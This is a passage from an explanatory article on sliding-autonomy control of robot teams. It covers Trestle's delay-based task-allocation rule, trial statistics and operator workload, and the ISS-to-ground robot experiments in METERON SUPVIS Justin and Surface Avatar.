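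| In the next room | None | 820 s | 1,028 s | Human | 61% |
| Space station, robot on Earth | 0.8 s | 900 s | 1,076 s | Human | 57% |
| Earth, robot on the Moon | 2.6 s | 1,080 s | 1,184 s | Human | 48% |
| Earth, robot on Mars | 25 min | 42 hours | 25 hours | Robot | 0.4% |

The choice changes at a delay of 5.2 seconds. Under the rule, a robot on Mars could also keep trying after a failure. If its chance of success on each attempt stayed at 0.4, it would finish after 1,340 seconds on average, or about 22 minutes, which is less time than a single signal exchange with Earth takes.

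This result shows a weakness in the rule, which counts only time. With an operator on Earth, the rule would let a robot on Mars attempt a task at which it fails 99 times in 100. That is reasonable if a failed attempt leaves the beam undamaged, but not if it bends the only beam available. The value-based test for delegation includes the consequences of a mistake. Sellner and colleagues considered adding repair, labour and hardware costs to their rule but left this for later work.

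### 120 trials with two operators

The team wanted to test the system with people from outside the project. But after 14 hours of training, the newcomers were still three times slower than experts, so two project members operated it instead.

Each trial consisted of building one side of the square. Two operators each did 12 trials under full teleoperation, 16 under system-initiative control and 20 under mixed-initiative control. The robots also did 24 trials alone, for a total of 120. The operators sat with their backs to the robots, watched video from one camera and a computer drawing of the parts, and steered with a puck-like knob. In the system-initiative trials, they worked on something else with their screens off until a sound signaled them to help. In the mixed-initiative trials, they watched constantly and had instructions to take over whenever they could do part of the job faster.

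Sellner and colleagues cite communication delay as one reason for developing sliding autonomy, but they do not describe adding any delay to the experiment. Their teleoperation times are therefore a best case for an operator on Earth controlling robots in orbit or beyond.

Working alone, the robots completed 75 per cent of the sides, while teleoperation succeeded in 96 per cent of trials. Success generally rose with the amount of human involvement. Teleoperation was much slower, averaging 729 to 911 seconds per side, compared with 437 to 492 seconds when the robots worked alone or under either form of sliding autonomy.

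The difference in reliability matters more for larger structures. If failures are independent, the chance of completing all four sides is

0.75⁴ ≈ 32% for the robots alone, and 0.96⁴ ≈ 85% under teleoperation.

The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger than for a difference in success. Teleoperation failed in one of 24 trials and the robots failed in six of 24, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally reliable. The average times also leave out failed trials, which favours the robots. Both operators belonged to the project, so the results show what a skilled person can do with this system but not how well it would suit anyone else.

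### When the robots fail to ask for help

One operator's success rate under system-initiative control was no better than that of the robots alone. The operator could help only when asked, and the robots asked only when the software recognised a problem or predicted that the human would be faster. Suppose the robots would fail on 25 per cent of sides and the software notices half of those failures in time. If the operator rescues 96 per cent of the cases that the software reports, the overall success rate is

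75% + 25% × 0.5 × 96% = 87%.

If the software detects none of its own failures, the rate stays at 75 per cent, however skilled the operator is. Sellner and colleagues therefore recommend mixed-initiative control when a system can't detect most of its failures.

The result could also be due to bad luck. An operator with a true success rate of 87 per cent would still have about a one in seven chance of succeeding in 12 or fewer of 16 trials, and so doing no better than the robots.

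The same operator was slower on average under mixed-initiative control than when only answering requests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues suggest that the operator may have been too eager and taken over tasks the robots would have finished sooner.

### The operator's workload

After each trial, the operators rated the mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort and frustration on a standard NASA questionnaire. The workload score for teleoperation was about twice that for sliding autonomy. The team had expected system-initiative control to be the easiest, because the operator only had to respond to requests. One operator found it easy, but the other found it frustrating.

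The rule for choosing who tries next may have contributed to this. A strong operator beats the robot's expected time on many tasks, so the software keeps interrupting that person. A weak operator gets few requests and may spend most of the time on call but idle. Simmons and colleagues later wrote that operators who did not have to watch the team constantly had a much lower workload, but in the 2006 experiment that was true of only one of the two operators.

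### Understanding a problem after an interruption

An operator who has been doing something else needs time to understand what has gone wrong. Sellner and colleagues tested this with 32 people, who played a video game between trials. They then watched a recording of a failed attempt to insert a beam and had to identify which of seven errors had occurred. The recordings were a still picture or lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and the team combined each length with four displays:

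- video from the Roving Eye
- that video and a computer drawing of the beam and node
- that video and two other camera views
- all of these together

People answered fastest when they saw 5 to 10 seconds of the Roving Eye's video with the drawing. They took longer with a still picture, which showed them less. They also took longer with a 20-second recording, partly because the clock started with the recording and nobody could answer until it ended. Extra camera views also slowed people down, perhaps because they had to combine several pictures in their heads.

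The most accurate answers came from 20-second recordings and displays with extra camera views. Whether to favor accuracy or speed depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, which the experiment did not measure because it stopped once people had chosen an answer. If a longer recording adds 15 seconds to each answer and a wrong answer wastes 300 seconds on the wrong repair (again, invented figures), the longer recording saves time when it prevents more than one error in 20 requests. With an operator on Earth and a robot on Mars, a wrong repair could waste a sol, so accuracy would nearly always matter more than speed.

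### A task the operator could not give back

Operators had no effective way to return a task the software had given them. If the software assigned a task to a person because that person was usually faster, and the person tried to hand it back, the software compared the expected times again and usually returned the task to the person at once. Unless the two times were very close, it took many such exchanges to change the outcome. The software could not account for someone being tired or busy, or not wanting the task.

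The records also gave too much credit to whoever finished a task. If a robot gave up with a beam almost fully inserted and the human finished in 20 seconds, the software recorded a 20-second attempt by the human. That made the human look faster than they were and led to more requests later. The software also didn't track how many tasks an operator already had, so several robots could call the same person and then stand idle.

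Sellner and colleagues proposed letting the operator refuse a task outright or force the robot to make the next attempt. Simmons and colleagues wanted operators to be able to help without taking over, for example by telling a robot to use a different node. Such short instructions would save much more time on their frame of nine nodes and 12 beams than on a square.

### Early tests from orbit

Space agencies have since tested a different arrangement, in which an astronaut in orbit commands robots on the ground below. A crew orbiting Mars would face only a short communication delay. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, by Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, reviews several experiments that prepared for this using the International Space Station and robots on Earth.

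In 2009 an astronaut sent files of commands to a Canadian rover, much as controllers do with Mars rovers, and could not intervene after sending a file. The rover completed six sequences in three hours. In Kontur-2, between 2015 and 2017, cosmonauts on the space station felt the forces on a robot through a joystick, with a delay of less than 30 milliseconds. The station needed a direct radio link to keep the delay that short, which limited each session to about eight minutes. Relay satellites allow sessions of several hours, but the signal's round trip takes about 0.8 seconds.

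In 2013, NASA had three astronauts operate the K10 rover over a slower link, with a delay of up to 750 milliseconds. They used it to survey a site, deploy a simulated radio telescope and inspect it. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut could perceive, understand and predict the rover's situation more than 67 per cent of the time. It attributes much of this to an interactive 3D display, which fits Trestle's finding that a simple drawing helped people understand a problem quickly.

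### A humanoid robot with a short list of actions

In METERON SUPVIS Justin, run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and ESA, astronauts used a tablet to command Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot on wheels, in a simulated Martian solar farm near Munich. Three astronauts took part in August 2017 and a fourth in March 2018. DLR's *So far and yet so near* (2018) describes the last session, on 17 August 2018, in which Alexander Gerst commanded the robot.

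The robot's software worked out which actions the robot could currently perform with each nearby object. Filters set by mission control then removed actions that were irrelevant to the task. The astronaut tapped an object in the live video and picked an action from a short list, and the robot planned and carried out the movements. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2018) describes responsibility for decisions as shared between the crew and the robot. Mission control also had a share, because its filters limited the astronaut's choices.

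In the 2017 and March 2018 sessions, the astronauts completed every scenario, including some they had not trained for before their flight. *Knowledge driven orbit-to-ground teleoperation of a robot coworker* (Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, 2020) reports on the two sessions in 2018, which moved on to maintenance and assembly. The interface let astronauts choose actions but not steer the robot's arms directly. All four astronauts in the earlier sessions asked for commands that combined several actions and for direct control when the robot couldn't solve a problem.

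In Analog-1, another ESA and DLR experiment, an astronaut made the opposite request. After controlling a robot's arm directly, with force feedback, the astronaut asked whether the robot could do more by itself, according to Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon*.

### Letting the astronaut choose

Surface Avatar, which DLR and ESA ran from 2022 to 2025, responded to both requests. *Introduction to Surface Avatar* (Lii, Schmaus and colleagues, 2022) calls its approach scalable autonomy, because the astronaut can raise or lower a robot's autonomy to suit the task or personal preference. The astronaut therefore made the decision that Trestle had left to software, which calculated who should make the next attempt.

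According to *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025), an astronaut who is steering the robot can give it a task at any moment, which ends direct control. Trestle's operators lacked such a simple way to return a task. Once Justin starts the task, it accepts no steering commands until it has finished. This prevents two sources of commands from competing, but it also rules out the mid-task takeover that mixed-initiative control allows.

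The handover can cause an accident. In an early version, the robot's hand copied the position of the astronaut's grip control as soon as direct control began. If the robot's hand was closed and the control was open, the hand sprang open. Engineers changed the software so that the hand stays still until the astronaut moves the control past the hand's current position. If the robot is already holding an object, the hand also locks, and the astronaut has to unlock it before releasing the object.

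To deal with the 0.8-second delay while driving, the astronaut steers a virtual robot that responds on the screen without delay, and the real robot follows. Software on the real robot slows it near obstacles. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a similar local model in 1967.

### From three robots to a robot with a bad leg

In July 2023, Frank Rubio oversaw a lander's arm, Rollin' Justin and ESA's Interact rover as they took a seismometer from the lander and placed it on the ground. He mostly pointed and clicked, and took direct control when he needed it, according to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*. *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team* (Lii, Krueger et al., 2024) reports that in January 2024 two robots handled the same component at once for the first time in the series. Handling a component together is closer to construction work than taking turns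 is, because each robot's movements affect the other's.

Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the last session, on 24 July 2025. He told Spot, a four-legged robot, to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer point, then used Rollin' Justin to take the containers to a lander. According to ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025), Spot navigated on its own, while Kim guided Justin with a mix of direct control and ready-made commands. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that he completed all the tasks, including optional ones, in two and a half hours.

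The ground team had also prepared a surprise fault. After Kim used the Interact rover to carry Bert, a small four-legged robot, to a cave, one of Bert's legs jammed. Kim had the robot try different ways of walking and rated each one until it found a gait that worked on three legs. He then steered it through the cave with a joystick.

Bauer and colleagues report that astronauts also completed every assigned task in the six sessions before 2025, four of which were preliminary. This shows one person can manage several different robots over a short delay. But unlike Trestle's team, the organisers did not publish a comparison of the same task under different control modes, so it is unclear how much time or effort the choice of modes saved. ESA says the series helped identify which tasks astronauts prefer to control directly, but its announcement does not list them.

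Rollin' Justin also had the advantage of recognising objects by printed markers, much like Trestle's bar codes. Builders could put markers on beams and equipment sent from Earth to Mars, but not on the Martian rocks a robot might have to move first.

ESA's *A robotic real time strategy game in space* (2025) describes starting each session with a handshake, in which the astronaut felt an engineer on the ground shake the robot's hand. This helped operators get used to the delay, which ESA gives as 850 milliseconds. The handshake and the joystick would be impractical between Earth and Mars, and even Kim's method of teaching Bert to walk would be slow, because the robot would have to wait for a rating from Earth after every attempt.
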